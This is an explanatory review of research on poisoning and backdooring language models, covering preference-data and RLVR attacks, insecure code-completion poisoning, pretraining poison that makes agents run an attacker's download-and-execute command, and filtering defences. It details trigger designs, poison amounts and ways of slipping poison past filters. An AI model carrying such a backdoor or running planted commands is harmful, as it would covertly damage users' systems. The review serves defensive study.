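With 0.5% of the preference data poisoned, the reward model already preferred the harmful answer more often than not when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, its accuracy stayed at about 74% at every poisoning rate. The attack needed about ten times as much poisoned data, or 5%, to affect the final language model, and the 13-billion-parameter model also needed 5%.

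When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only requests about murder, the attack worked at a poisoning rate of 3%, but the backdoor barely spread to other topics. They also found that fine-tuning alone on the poisoned data produced no general backdoor, and concluded that the backdoor generalized because of reinforcement learning. The need for reinforcement learning probably depends on the setup, since Souly and colleagues later planted a similar backdoor through fine-tuning alone.

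The attack also relies on the developer reusing the raters' prompts for reinforcement learning, because otherwise the trigger would never appear at that stage. Rando and Tramèr note that a developer could have one person write the prompt and another rank the answers, but they didn't test this.

### Longer answers and favoured brands

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) allows the attacker only to flip preference labels, because many raters can't edit prompts. The attacker's goal is to make the model write longer answers, which cost more because companies charge by the token. The paper's method, RankPoison, picks pairs in which the rejected answer is much longer than the preferred one but not much less safe, and flips their labels. Wang, Wu and colleagues flipped 5% of about 330,000 pairs, or roughly 16,500.

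The poisoned 7-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a longer answer than a clean model to 73.1% of prompts, and average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens. Flipping randomly chosen pairs that favoured the shorter answer gave 57.1%, only slightly more than the 50% or so expected when comparing two clean models trained separately. A version meant to affect only questions containing "How" gave longer answers to 70.2% of those questions, but it also affected the others, where the figure was 54.4%.

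In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added preference pairs that favoured answers praising or criticising a company, organisation or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. They used no trigger, and added 3,500 pairs (1%) to a dataset built from Reddit votes and 2,000 (4.6%) to an Anthropic dataset. The 11-billion-parameter language model generated 32 answers to each prompt, trained on the one the reward model scored highest, and repeated this three times.

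Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the share of answers with the desired mention kept rising and reached 10%. Of 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve attempts at praise, the mention appeared in at least 95% of answers. But people would quickly notice a model that praises Coca-Cola whatever the question, and they acknowledge that the attack can be too aggressive.

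The 1% figure also understates the share of poisoned data. The developer in this experiment fine-tuned the language model on the preferred answers before reinforcement learning, and 5.1% of that smaller dataset was poisoned. The model had therefore already been trained to write the answers that the reward model would favour.

### Model size and the share of poison

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. In one test, they poisoned 3% of the preference pairs (about 4,800) so that a short, ordinary question at the end of a prompt would make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They measured success by how much more often the model mentioned the target than an unpoisoned version of the same model did. Averaged over the four targets, the increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5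 9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5 14B.

Model size had no consistent effect in this test. Success averaged 8 points on the smallest Qwen-2.5 model, 78 on the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 on the 32-billion one. On Llama 2, it fell from 67 points on the 7-billion model to 12 on the 13-billion one. The trigger could matter more than the model. Using an out-of-place word as the trigger instead of the ordinary question raised the Tesla result on Llama 3 8B from 5.6 to 96.6 points.

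In the other test, Fu and colleagues swapped labels on 3,098 pairs (5%) to make answers less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient when the trigger appeared. In all six model families with more than one size, the average drop in quality was greater for the largest version than for the smallest. The drop is measured from the clean model's score, so larger models may have lost more simply because they started higher.

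Fu and colleagues also varied the poison share from 0.01% to 5% and reported that the logarithm of the mention rate rises in a straight line with the share. For Tesla and Llama 3 8B, they fitted

log f = 143.37r − 7.41

where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poison share. With natural logarithms, this gives 0.06% with no poison, 0.25% at a share of 1% and 4.5% at 3%. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a little poison can change behaviour dramatically, but their formula implies that a little poison does almost nothing and that the effect then grows quickly. It also can't hold for long. Their formula for Trump mentions in the same model passes 100% at a share of 2.7%.

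Triggers that weren't in the data also activated some of the backdoors. After training on poisoned prompts that gave the year as 2024 or 2025, Llama 3 8B also became much less helpful when told it was 2026 or 2027. A defender who searched for the exact trigger and removed it could miss these other triggers.

### Choosing pairs to attack DPO

DPO gives the most weight to pairs that contradict what the model has learned, so an attacker can gain by creating such pairs. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* They trained a clean model, found the pairs on which it agreed most strongly with the raters, then swapped the labels on those pairs and added a trigger.

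GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned Llama 2 model's answers from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, the model scored 3.42 with 0.5% selected poison, about the same as with 4% random poison (3.43) and well above its score with 0.5% random poison (2.26). After two passes, it scored only 2.09 with the selected poison. The attacker also needs the whole dataset and a model similar to the target. The best pairs to poison for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma.

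Without a trigger, attackers had to poison about 25% of the data even when they chose which pairs to poison. The dishonest labels then conflict with the honest ones, whereas with a trigger the model can fit both by treating the trigger as an exception.

It remains unclear whether DPO is easier to poison than a separate reward model. Attacks that poisoned randomly chosen pairs needed about 4% to 5% of the preference data in both cases. Choosing the most clear-cut pairs to poison didn't help Rando and Tramèr much, and Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the extra stage of learning with a separate reward model offers some protection. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) compares the two methods mathematically, but only for simplified models.

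### Rewards from a checking program

Few studies have examined poisoning in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The most detailed is *Backdoors in RLVR*, in which Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 poisoned tasks to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 maths, science or programming tasks. They did not change the checking program, which evaluates only the solution, so a response can earn the reward even if it also contains something harmful. They designed the poisoned tasks so that harmful responses would earn more than refusals.

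In five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, training on poisoned data raised the average share of harmful responses when the trigger was present from about 14% in the original models to 69%. The poisoned models still learned their tasks as well as models trained on clean data. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned tasks and hardly changed with the amount of clean data.

The count of 200 understates the exposure, because the model answered each task eight times in each of five passes, for a total of 8,000 scored responses. The trigger is also a long set of instructions, which a reviewer could spot much more easily than a single word. Even without poisoning, adding the trigger raised the model's compliance on one benchmark from 2% to 18%, compared with 59% after poisoning.

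### Why preference data takes more poison

Guo and colleagues also compared training methods and found that about 50 poisoned fine-tuning examples worked as well as 200 poisoned tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning with a reward model was the hardest to poison, even when they poisoned both the reward model's data and the prompts.

Fine-tuning on a poisoned answer directly raises the probability of every word in it. When the attacker poisons a reward model instead, the language model must generate a harmful answer itself before that answer can be rewarded. At a poison share of 0.5%, only one prompt in 200 provides an opportunity for this. A larger share makes the reward model more confident and provides more of these opportunities.

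DPO trains on the attacker's preferred answer, but only by comparing it with the rejected one. If an answer starts with a probability of one in a billion and training makes it a thousand times more probable, the model has learned the preference but will still almost never write the answer. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a milder case. With 10% of pairs poisoned to favour hostility towards AI, models learned the preference, but it carried over only partly to the answers they wrote.

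None of the experiments on preference pairs held the number of poisoned pairs fixed while greatly increasing the clean data, as Souly and colleagues did for fine-tuning. An attack that must poison at least 5% of a 42,500-pair dataset may therefore need 5% of a larger dataset, the same 2,100 or so pairs, or a number in between.

### Defences tested on preference data

Simple filters have done poorly. Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of preference pairs with the highest training loss, which cut the share of longer answers from 73.1% to 65.3% but raised the share of harmful answers from 9.9% to 12.0%. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried filters based on loss, gradients and the model's internal activity, but most missed the poison. Removing the pairs with the lowest loss caught about 60% of deliberately selected poisoned pairs but failed against randomly selected ones.

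Changing the training objective helped a little. When Fu and colleagues attacked Llama 2 7B, quality dropped by an average of 30.0 points with DPO and 28.6 with rDPO, a variant for noisy labels. IPO, which limits overfitting, reduced the drop to 22.7 but let the poison affect more answers to prompts without the trigger. rDPO may do little because an attacker's flips aren't random noise. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) addresses deliberate flips, and its experiments include cases where the defender misjudges how many labels the attacker can flip.

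Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest using separate sources for the reward model's data and the fine-tuning data. When they used a clean reward model to select among a poisoned model's answers, it rarely selected poisoned ones until most of the answers were poisoned. They didn't train a model this way, but the precaution needs no poison detector and would force an attacker to tamper with both datasets.

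### The attacks compared

| Study and date | What the attacker controls | Amount of poison (count and share) | Task | Model and size | Result | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, November 2023 | A rater's prompts and labels | 212 pairs (0.5%) for the reward model; about 2,100 (5%) for the final model | Comply with harmful requests after a trigger | Llama 2, 7 and 13 billion | Reward model accuracy fell from 73% to 43% at 0.5%; final model backdoored from 5% | None |
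| Wang and colleagues, November 2023 | Labels only, with access to the whole dataset | About 16,500 pairs; 5% | Longer answers, no trigger | Llama, 7 billion | Longer than the clean model on 73.1% of prompts; 57.1% with random flips | Removing high-loss pairs left 65.3% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, April 2024 | Pairs added to a dataset also used for fine-tuning | 2,000 pairs (4.6%) or 3,500 (1%) | Praise or criticise a chosen target, no trigger | FLAN-T5, 11 billion | 18 of 24 attacks reached at least 10% of answers | Clean reward model rarely chose poisoned answers at first |
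| Pathmanathan and colleagues, June 2024 | Prompts and labels, chosen using a clean copy of the model | About 212 pairs; 0.5% | Harmful answers after a trigger | Llama 2, 7 billion | Harmfulness 3.42 out of 5; 2.26 with random poison | Filters mostly failed |
| Fu and colleagues, October 2024 | Part of the pairs, including prompts and answers | About 4,800 pairs; 3% | Mention a brand or political topic after a trigger | 22 models, 0.5 to 32 billion | Mentions up 0.7 to 81.9 points | None |
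| Fu and colleagues, October 2024 | Prompts and labels | 3,098 pairs; 5% | Lower-quality answers after a trigger | Same models | Average drop of 13 to 33 points | In a separate test, IPO cut the drop from 30.0 to 22.7 points |
| Guo and colleagues, April 2026 | Tasks added to reinforcement learning, but not the checker | 200 tasks; about 2% | Harmful responses after a trigger | Five models, 3 to 14 billion | 61% to 76% | Four defences left 57% to 62%, from 69%, on a 3-billion model |

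## Poisoning code models and agents

Poisoned product recommendations or gibberish can do harm only if someone reads them. When a code model suggests insecure code and a programmer accepts it, the flaw can end up in software that many people use. With an agent, no programmer has to accept anything, because the software around the model runs the commands it writes. In the attack that Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining, the agent's command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace that script at any time, so the same memorised command could later do different damage.

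*Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (2024) points out that a backdoor in an agent can change any intermediate step, not only the final answer. An agent could therefore finish its task correctly and still do something harmful along the way.

Success is easier to score here than in free text because researchers can search the output for a particular function call or command, but they still have to decide what counts. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) counted only the exact flaw they had planted, not other insecure code. This excludes most accidental matches, but for two of their four flaws the model sometimes wrote insecure code before any poisoning, in one case for 12.5% of prompts when given ten tries. A match also doesn't prove that the attack would do damage. A programmer might reject the suggestion, and Hu and colleagues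 looked for the command in the agent's output without running it.

### Insecure suggestions in code completion

The first attacks targeted autocompletion, in which a model suggests how to continue a line as the programmer types. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) trained two completion systems on 2,800 popular GitHub repositories. One was based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The other was Pythia, a Microsoft code completer unrelated to the language model of the same name that Souly and colleagues later poisoned.

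The researchers tried to make the systems recommend a weak encryption mode, an obsolete protocol for secure connections, and too few rounds of computation when turning a password into a key. The trigger was any place in a program where the programmer makes one of these choices, so the attacker didn't need to change the victim's code. For each bad recommendation, the researchers added between 800 and 1,600 files to the training data.

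In the GPT-2 system, the insecure option became the top suggestion in 100%, 90.5% and 77.4% of test cases, up from less than 3%. Pythia was harder to poison, as the obsolete protocol was the top suggestion in 39.5% of cases and the weak encryption mode in none. Neither system became less accurate at completing code in general.

Schuster and colleagues also tried to target a single project, using text that appears in its files and hardly anywhere else. With poisoned data, the GPT-2 system put the insecure option first in 38% to 50% of cases in the targeted projects and 22% to 25% of cases elsewhere. The attack was stronger and more precise when they controlled the training and fine-tuned the finished model themselves, which is model poisoning. The figures were then 70% to 74% in the targeted projects and under 1% elsewhere.

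The researchers put the files into the training set themselves, but they also considered how an outsider might do it. Developers often choose repositories by their number of stars, which any GitHub user can award. In 2020, about 600 stars were enough to put a Python repository among the 5,000 most popular, and several websites sold stars.

"You Autocomplete Me" tested two detectors that look for unusual patterns in a model's internal activity. Even when calibrated on samples of the attacker's own files, they wrongly flagged between 18% and 90% of clean files. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean data and then fine-tunes the model on clean data, worked much better. In the GPT-2 system, it cut the success rates of the two attacks tested from 100% and 90.5% to almost zero, while accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Pythia lost about seven points and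 still suggested the obsolete protocol first in 7.3% of cases.

### Hiding the insecure code

A developer can run a static analyser, a program that checks code for known flaws without executing it, and discard the files it flags. Aghakhani and colleagues found that, for one of the flaws they tested, an existing rule caught every poisoned file when the insecure code appeared as ordinary code. They got around this by moving the insecure code into comments and similar text, which analysers usually skip but models train on. In a second version, called TrojanPuzzle, they left out a telltale part of the insecure code, and the model learned to fill the gap with a word from elsewhere in the programmer's file.

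They fine-tuned a code model with 350 million parameters on 80,000 files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. This table shows the share of prompts for which the model wrote the planted flaw at least once, averaged over the four flaws and three lengths of training:

| Where the insecure code was | Ten tries | Fifty tries |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | 41.9% | 56.9% |
| In comments | 41.3% | 54.6% |
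| In comments, with a part missing (TrojanPuzzle) | 20.4% | 38.5% |

Moving the code into comments therefore barely reduced the attack's success rate, while leaving part of it out halved the rate at ten tries. Doubling the clean data lowered TrojanPuzzle's ten-try rate only from 20.4% to 20.0%. This agrees with the later finding of Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned items matters more than their share. A model with 2.7 billion parameters was slightly harder to poison.

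The flaw that was hardest to plant was also the rarest in the study's 18,310 repositories. Its insecure code appeared only seven times, while the code for the two easiest flaws appeared 87 and 504 times. Poisoning may work best when it reinforces an insecure pattern that the model has already learned from ordinary programmers' code.

Fine-pruning was less successful than it had been for Schuster and colleagues. On the one flaw tested, it cut TrojanPuzzle's ten-try rate from 55% to 25% after ten passes over clean data. The pruning may have contributed little, since ten passes over the *poisoned* data in a separate test left a rate of 17.5%. The defence also depends on the supposedly clean data containing no poison. Three passes over clean files cut TrojanPuzzle's rate to 37.5%, but three passes had no effect when ten of the 10,000 files were poisoned.

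### Code poisoning in 2026

*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) examines code classifiers and models that repair bugs. It lists three conditions for a poisoned program to survive data cleaning: the program must compile, behave as it did before it was poisoned, and contain a trigger that is rare in ordinary code. Poison for completion models has faced looser requirements. Schuster and colleagues let their planted files stop working because nobody runs training data. Code placed in a comment does not need to work either, since it never runs.

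CodeTracer, a 2026 tool from the University of Louisville and the University of North Texas, is used after an attack has succeeded. It takes one insecure completion and looks for the training files that caused it. According to Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026), it summarises the flaw, picks the 500 most similar files, and has a language model judge each one.

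A tool for tracing an insecure completion back to poisoned training files missed fewer than 3% of the poisoned files in a pool of more than a million Python files. Removing the files it found brought attack success close to zero. Each search took about 47 seconds and cost about a third of a dollar. Two attacks designed to fool the tool raised its miss rate to no more than a few percent. However, a search can start only after someone notices an insecure completion. The three flaws in the test are also common in innocent code, so programmers who merely made a mistake could be blamed for poisoning.

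### A command that survives clean training

Hu and colleagues tested whether an attacker who can only add documents to a pretraining corpus could make a future agent run a command. They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They trained each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison.

The rest of the training was clean and consisted of fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, many of them about using a terminal, then direct preference optimisation on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and finally reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks with checkable answers.

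The attacks used two kinds of trigger. The ordinary-text trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which people working with that company's systems might type anyway. The rare-string trigger was a row of unusual symbols that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read, such as a web page.

This table gives the share of prompts for which the finished agent wrote the malicious command at least once in 32 tries. Each figure is an average over three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets:

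| Parameters | Ordinary-text trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

Single-try rates were lower, at 50.9% and 1.8% for the largest agents. Average success rose with model size for both triggers, but varied widely between runs of the same size. One 1.7-billion-parameter model might be compromised on a quarter of prompts, and another trained in the same way on more than four fifths.

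For the largest models with the ordinary-text trigger, clean fine-tuning raised the backdoor's average success rate from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0%, probably because the pretrained models had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed the rate very little.

The backdoor also worked with paths that weren't in the poisoned documents. After fine-tuning, it succeeded in the largest models 92.0% of the time with new paths and 92.2% of the time with paths from the poisoned documents, so these models had learned to react to a general pattern.

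The two triggers were tested on different requests, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between them is due to the trigger. The ordinary-text prompts were requests for help setting up a system, where downloading and running a script is fairly normal. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, such as finding files, and Hu and colleagues excluded requests to download or install anything.

### Misfires and ordinary performance

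Poisoned agents almost never wrote the command without a trigger. They wrote it in 0.0% of responses to a standard set of 300 terminal requests, at every model size and every stage after pretraining. When the trigger was removed from the rare-string tasks, they wrote it in at most 0.06% of outputs. Models trained without poison never wrote the command, even when the trigger was present.

Hu and colleagues report no control test of the ordinary-text trigger on similar setup requests with another company's name in the path. The backdoor might also activate on some of those requests, which would make it easier to discover by accident.

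The poison had no clear effect on ordinary performance. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. After all the training, their output exactly matched the reference command for 11.5% of terminal requests, compared with 11.9% for the unpoisoned model. These low scores show that the models were weak agents by current standards, although a command that differs from the reference can still be correct.

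### Much weaker results with less poison

The abstract of Hu and colleagues' paper mentions the 92% success rate and then adds that success stays above zero when the poison share falls to 0.0005%. The two results come from different triggers. The tests at lower shares on the same corpus used the rare string, with one 4-billion-parameter model for each amount of poison:

| Poison share | Documents | At least once in 32 tries | Single try |
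|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

At the lowest two shares, the agent wrote the command at least once on eight and fourteen of the 1,000 test prompts. Hu and colleagues attribute the slightly higher rate at the lowest share to chance. The rate was 0% when the trigger was absent, which suggests that a trace of the backdoor survived, but the attack would be very unreliable.

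In other single runs, they gave each model size its own corpus, from 15 to 100 billion tokens. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed in every combination they tried, including the largest model with the ordinary-text trigger. They didn't test that model and trigger with any amount between 250 and about 500,000 poisoned documents, so the number needed for the 92.7% attack could be anywhere in that range.

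The finding that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor evidently doesn't apply to this one. Those documents contained 420,000 tokens and planted a backdoor that produced gibberish. Here, 2,500 shorter documents contained about 500,000 tokens, but the command still hardly ever appeared. Either a command is harder to plant than gibberish, or it fades more during later training, which the gibberish models never went through.

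One result goes the other way. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens reached 20.8% with the rare string and 50,000 poisoned documents, while models of that size averaged only 4.0% with about ten times as many poisoned documents in the larger corpus. Results vary so much between runs that it would be unwise to fit a curve to the single results.

### Stating the behaviour instead of demonstrating it

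All these results come from poison in which the link between the trigger and the command is stated as a fact. Hu and colleagues also tested poison made up of example conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Zhang and colleagues had used the same general approach for their pretraining attacks.

Statements worked far better than demonstrations, even though demonstrations look more like what the agent will later see. At the same 0.1% share, the largest models wrote the command for 92.7% of ordinary-text prompts after statements and 3.2% after demonstrations. For the rare string, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%.

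Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of reply, which later training on clean conversations can overwrite. A stated fact instead becomes part of the model's general knowledge, which the model can draw on when it chooses an action. Clean training on how to use a terminal teaches the agent a new format without contradicting that fact. This explanation fits their results, but they didn't test it directly.

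Zhang and colleagues failed to plant a lasting jailbreak using chat transcripts, but stated facts might have worked better. If so, earlier experiments may have underestimated pretraining poison. However, a jailbreak has to produce many different harmful answers, while the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' study only has to produce one fixed command. Their study leaves open whether an attacker could plant more flexible behaviour, such as writing a subtle flaw suited to each program the agent edits.

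They also argue that stated facts are harder to filter out, because a defender can't simply look for planted chat transcripts. But every poisoned document contains essentially the same command, so a defender who counted repeated commands or web addresses in the corpus might notice one that appears in half a million documents.

### Poisoning an agent's fine-tuning data

An attacker who can alter the fine-tuning data doesn't have to rely on an earlier backdoor surviving later training. Developers often fine-tune agents on records of agents doing tasks such as browsing the web or using tools. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) examines three ways to attack this process: poisoned fine-tuning data, a base model that already has a backdoor, and a poisoned environment in which the agent works. The third might let an outsider influence the records without access to the dataset.

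Coding agents are an obvious target because they routinely run commands. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft study by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (November 2026), describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can both lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Poisoning a checkpoint is model poisoning rather than data poisoning.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes a second Microsoft study from that month, which is easy to confuse with the first. Its technique, Lazarus, plants a backdoor by directly editing fewer than ten neurons. Lazarus uses no training data, so the study doesn't show how much poisoned data an agent attack would need.

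*Kerkoporta* (2026) tests backdoors in conditions closer to real use. It fine-tunes them into coding agents and evaluates the agents in Claude Code, Codex and Pi, three programs that let a model edit files and use a terminal. It measures false triggers, and also performance on two coding benchmarks before and after the attack. The benchmarks are a more demanding test of ordinary ability than the single command that Hu and colleagues asked for.

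*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven attacks that tamper with an agent's plans, memory or tools while it is running. None of them changes the training data, although the study is sometimes listed alongside data poisoning attacks. For GPT models, attacks on memory succeeded 78% of the time on average, attacks on tools 60% and attacks on planning 44%.

One of the seven is based on BadAgent, which originally planted its backdoor through fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues instead applied it at run time, and it succeeded on only 7% to 10% of coding tasks. This low rate is therefore not evidence that poisoned fine-tuning data would fail. They also tested a defence, designed for chatbots, that looks for words the model gives suspiciously high probabilities. In agents, the difference in probability between malicious and ordinary words was small and inconsistent.

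### The attacks compared

| Study and date | What the attacker controls | Amount of poison (count and share) | Task | Model and size | Result | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues, July 2020 | Files in public code repositories | 800 to 1,600 files per recommendation; share not reported | Recommend insecure security settings | GPT-2 system, over 100 million; Pythia code completer | Top suggestion in 77% to 100% of cases on GPT-2; 0% and 40% on Pythia | Detectors flagged 18% to 90% of clean files; fine-pruning cut success to near zero on GPT-2 |
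| Aghakhani and colleagues, January 2023 | Files in the fine-tuning set | 160 files; 0.2% | Write one of four security flaws | CodeGen, 350 million and 2.7 billion | Any of ten tries, smaller model: 41% with poison in comments, 20% with TrojanPuzzle | Fine-pruning left 53% and 25% on one flaw |
| Hu and colleagues, October 2026 | Documents in the pretraining corpus | About 500,000 documents; 0.1% | Write a malicious command when a company's name appears in a file path | Qwen3 design, 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion | Any of 32 tries: 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% by size; 3.2% at 4 billion with demonstrations | Survived clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning |
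| Hu and colleagues, October 2026 | Documents in the pretraining corpus | About 500,000 documents; 0.1% | Write the command after a rare string | Same models | Any of 32 tries: 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5% by size; 0.0% at 4 billion with demonstrations | Same training |
| Hu and colleagues, October 2026 | Documents in the pretraining corpus | 50,000 documents (0.01%) or 2,500 (0.0005%) | Write the command after a rare string | Qwen3 design, 4 billion | Any of 32 tries: 0.8% and 1.4%, one run each | Same training |
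| Feng and colleagues, January 2026 | The agent's plans, memory or tools at run time (not data poisoning) | No training data changed | Harmful actions in coding tasks, such as deleting a database | Five open models | 7% to 10% for the attack based on BadAgent | Word probabilities gave only a weak signal |

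## Defences that clean the data before training

Developers already discard much of the text they collect, so they can try to prevent poisoning by discarding poisoned examples too. A filter can do this only if poisoned examples differ from clean ones in some way it can measure, such as repeated wording, an odd word or a harmful answer. An attacker who knows what the filter measures can often write poisoned examples that get past it.

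### How much a filter has to catch

A filter doesn't have to catch everything. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents planted a gibberish backdoor, but 100 did not. Suppose that 100 documents are always too few, and that an attacker plants N. The filter then has to catch at least this share of them:

1 − 100/N

That is 60% if the attacker plants 250 documents, 96% for 2,500 and 99.6% for 25,000.

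These figures are a rough estimate, not a published result, and they are based on the threshold for a single attack. The malicious command that Hu and colleagues planted hardly ever appeared even with 2,500 documents, so a much weaker filter might have stopped it. The estimate also holds only if the filter's catch rate stays constant as the attacker adds documents, but an attacker who finds one wording that gets through can use it in all of them.

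Filters also flag clean documents by mistake. The largest model in the Souly experiments trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents if each has 1,000 tokens. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of clean documents would discard 2.6 million of them. If it also caught 150 of 250 poisoned documents, only about one in 17,000 flagged documents would be poisoned, and there would be too many to check by hand. Losing 1% of a web corpus is probably tolerable, since ordinary quality filters remove far more, but it would matter more if the losses fell mainly on one subject or dialect.

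### Duplicates, low quality and unknown sources

Deduplication removes identical or nearly identical documents, so it should stop an attacker who posts the same page thousands of times. However, Graf and colleagues found that it made no difference to the planted comments they studied, presumably because their filter compared whole pages. An attacker can also evade deduplication by having a language model word each copy differently.

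Quality filters look for text that reads badly. They would remove the jumbled words of the *Winter Soldier* attack, but they don't check whether a text is true. In one test by Graf and colleagues, a page with a comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia scored about 300 times what it needed to pass the filter.

Developers can also judge a document by its provenance, meaning where it came from and who could have changed it. Graf and colleagues suggest three ways to do this:

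- strip out comments, or filter them separately from the rest of the page
- give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account
- compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added user text as riskier

The researchers didn't test any of these defences. The second would probably affect few pages, because only about 0.8% of the pages they scanned accept comments without an account. Changing WordPress's default settings could also help, because WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comments.

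Provenance checks depend on a text's source rather than its wording, so they could stop poison that nobody can recognise by reading it. They fail when the attacker works through a trusted source, such as a contractor the developer has hired.

### Odd words

ONION, a defence from 2020, looks for words that don't fit. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) explains that it deletes each word in turn and uses a small language model to measure how the text's perplexity changes:

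score of a word = perplexity of the full text − perplexity without that word

ONION scores each word by how much more probable the sentence becomes without it, and removes words with high scores. It would remove "flumbrick" from "the acting was flumbrick dull", because the sentence is far more probable without that word. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) classes ONION as a defence for inputs to a trained model, but a developer can run the same check on training examples.

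Fendley and colleagues found that researchers had tested attacks against ONION more often than against any other common defence, and nearly all the attacks got past it. Some used several trigger words, so deleting any one of them hardly improved the text. Others used a grammatical phrase, a sentence structure or a writing style, so there was no odd word to delete. This result probably makes ONION look somewhat worse than it is, because ONION is a standard test and researchers have little reason to publish a new attack that it stops.

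*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports similar results for models that sort news stories by topic. Against ONION, an attack with scattered trigger words still succeeded 26% to 50% of the time, depending on the model. An attack with a fixed phrase succeeded every time, and the paper's own attack, which uses an emotional writing style as the trigger, succeeded at least 98% of the time.

Other word-based defences also look at labels. DeBITE, for example, removes words that are strongly correlated with one label. According to Fendley and colleagues, it worked against clean-label poison and against an attack that used several trigger words and that ONION had missed. It's less clear how to use DeBITE on free-text answers, which have no labels.

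### Clusters in a model's internal activity

A language model turns each text into long lists of numbers, called internal representations, before it produces an answer. If a backdoor makes the model treat all triggered texts alike, their representations may also be similar, even when the texts share no unusual word.

Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, searches for this pattern. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as finding unusual directions in the representations and removing the examples that lie along them. Each example gets a score:

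sᵢ = [v · (hᵢ − h̄)]²

Here hᵢ is the example's representation, h̄ is the average over the dataset, and v is the direction in which the representations vary most. A high score means the example lies far from the average in that direction.

CUBE groups the representations into clusters and removes the outliers. *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022), which introduced CUBE, reported that it effectively removes poisoned examples. Fendley and colleagues later reported that it worked well against triggers based on style, but had almost no effect on an attack with several triggers and little effect on clean-label poison.

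CUBE also did poorly when very little of the data was poisoned. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) tested it on six attacks that each poisoned 0.3% of a dataset of film-review sentences. CUBE lowered their success rates by only 2 to 6 percentage points. The success rate of the one attack that used style as its trigger fell only from 27% to 22%. The poisoned examples may have been too few to form a cluster that CUBE could find.

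Poisoned examples are also harder to filter out when the answers are free text. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) tested CUBE on a question-answering dataset, where CUBE wrongly flagged many clean examples as poisoned. The paper's own filter, GraCeFul, separated clean examples from poisoned ones better.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave data-cleaning defences a hard test with *Phantom Transfer*, the attack that hides a preference in ordinary instruction data. They instructed a model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it write short answers to everyday requests. They then deleted every answer in which they could detect the preference and fine-tuned other models on the rest.

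They tried four filters based on representations. With GPT-4.1 mini as the victim, they measured how often the model named the target when asked for its favourite in a category:

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a random 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
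| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |

Spectral signatures did no better than deleting examples at random, but the test was unusually unfavourable to this kind of filter. Every example in the dataset was poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. The representations also came from a separate model for comparing sentences, whereas the original method uses those of the poisoned model.

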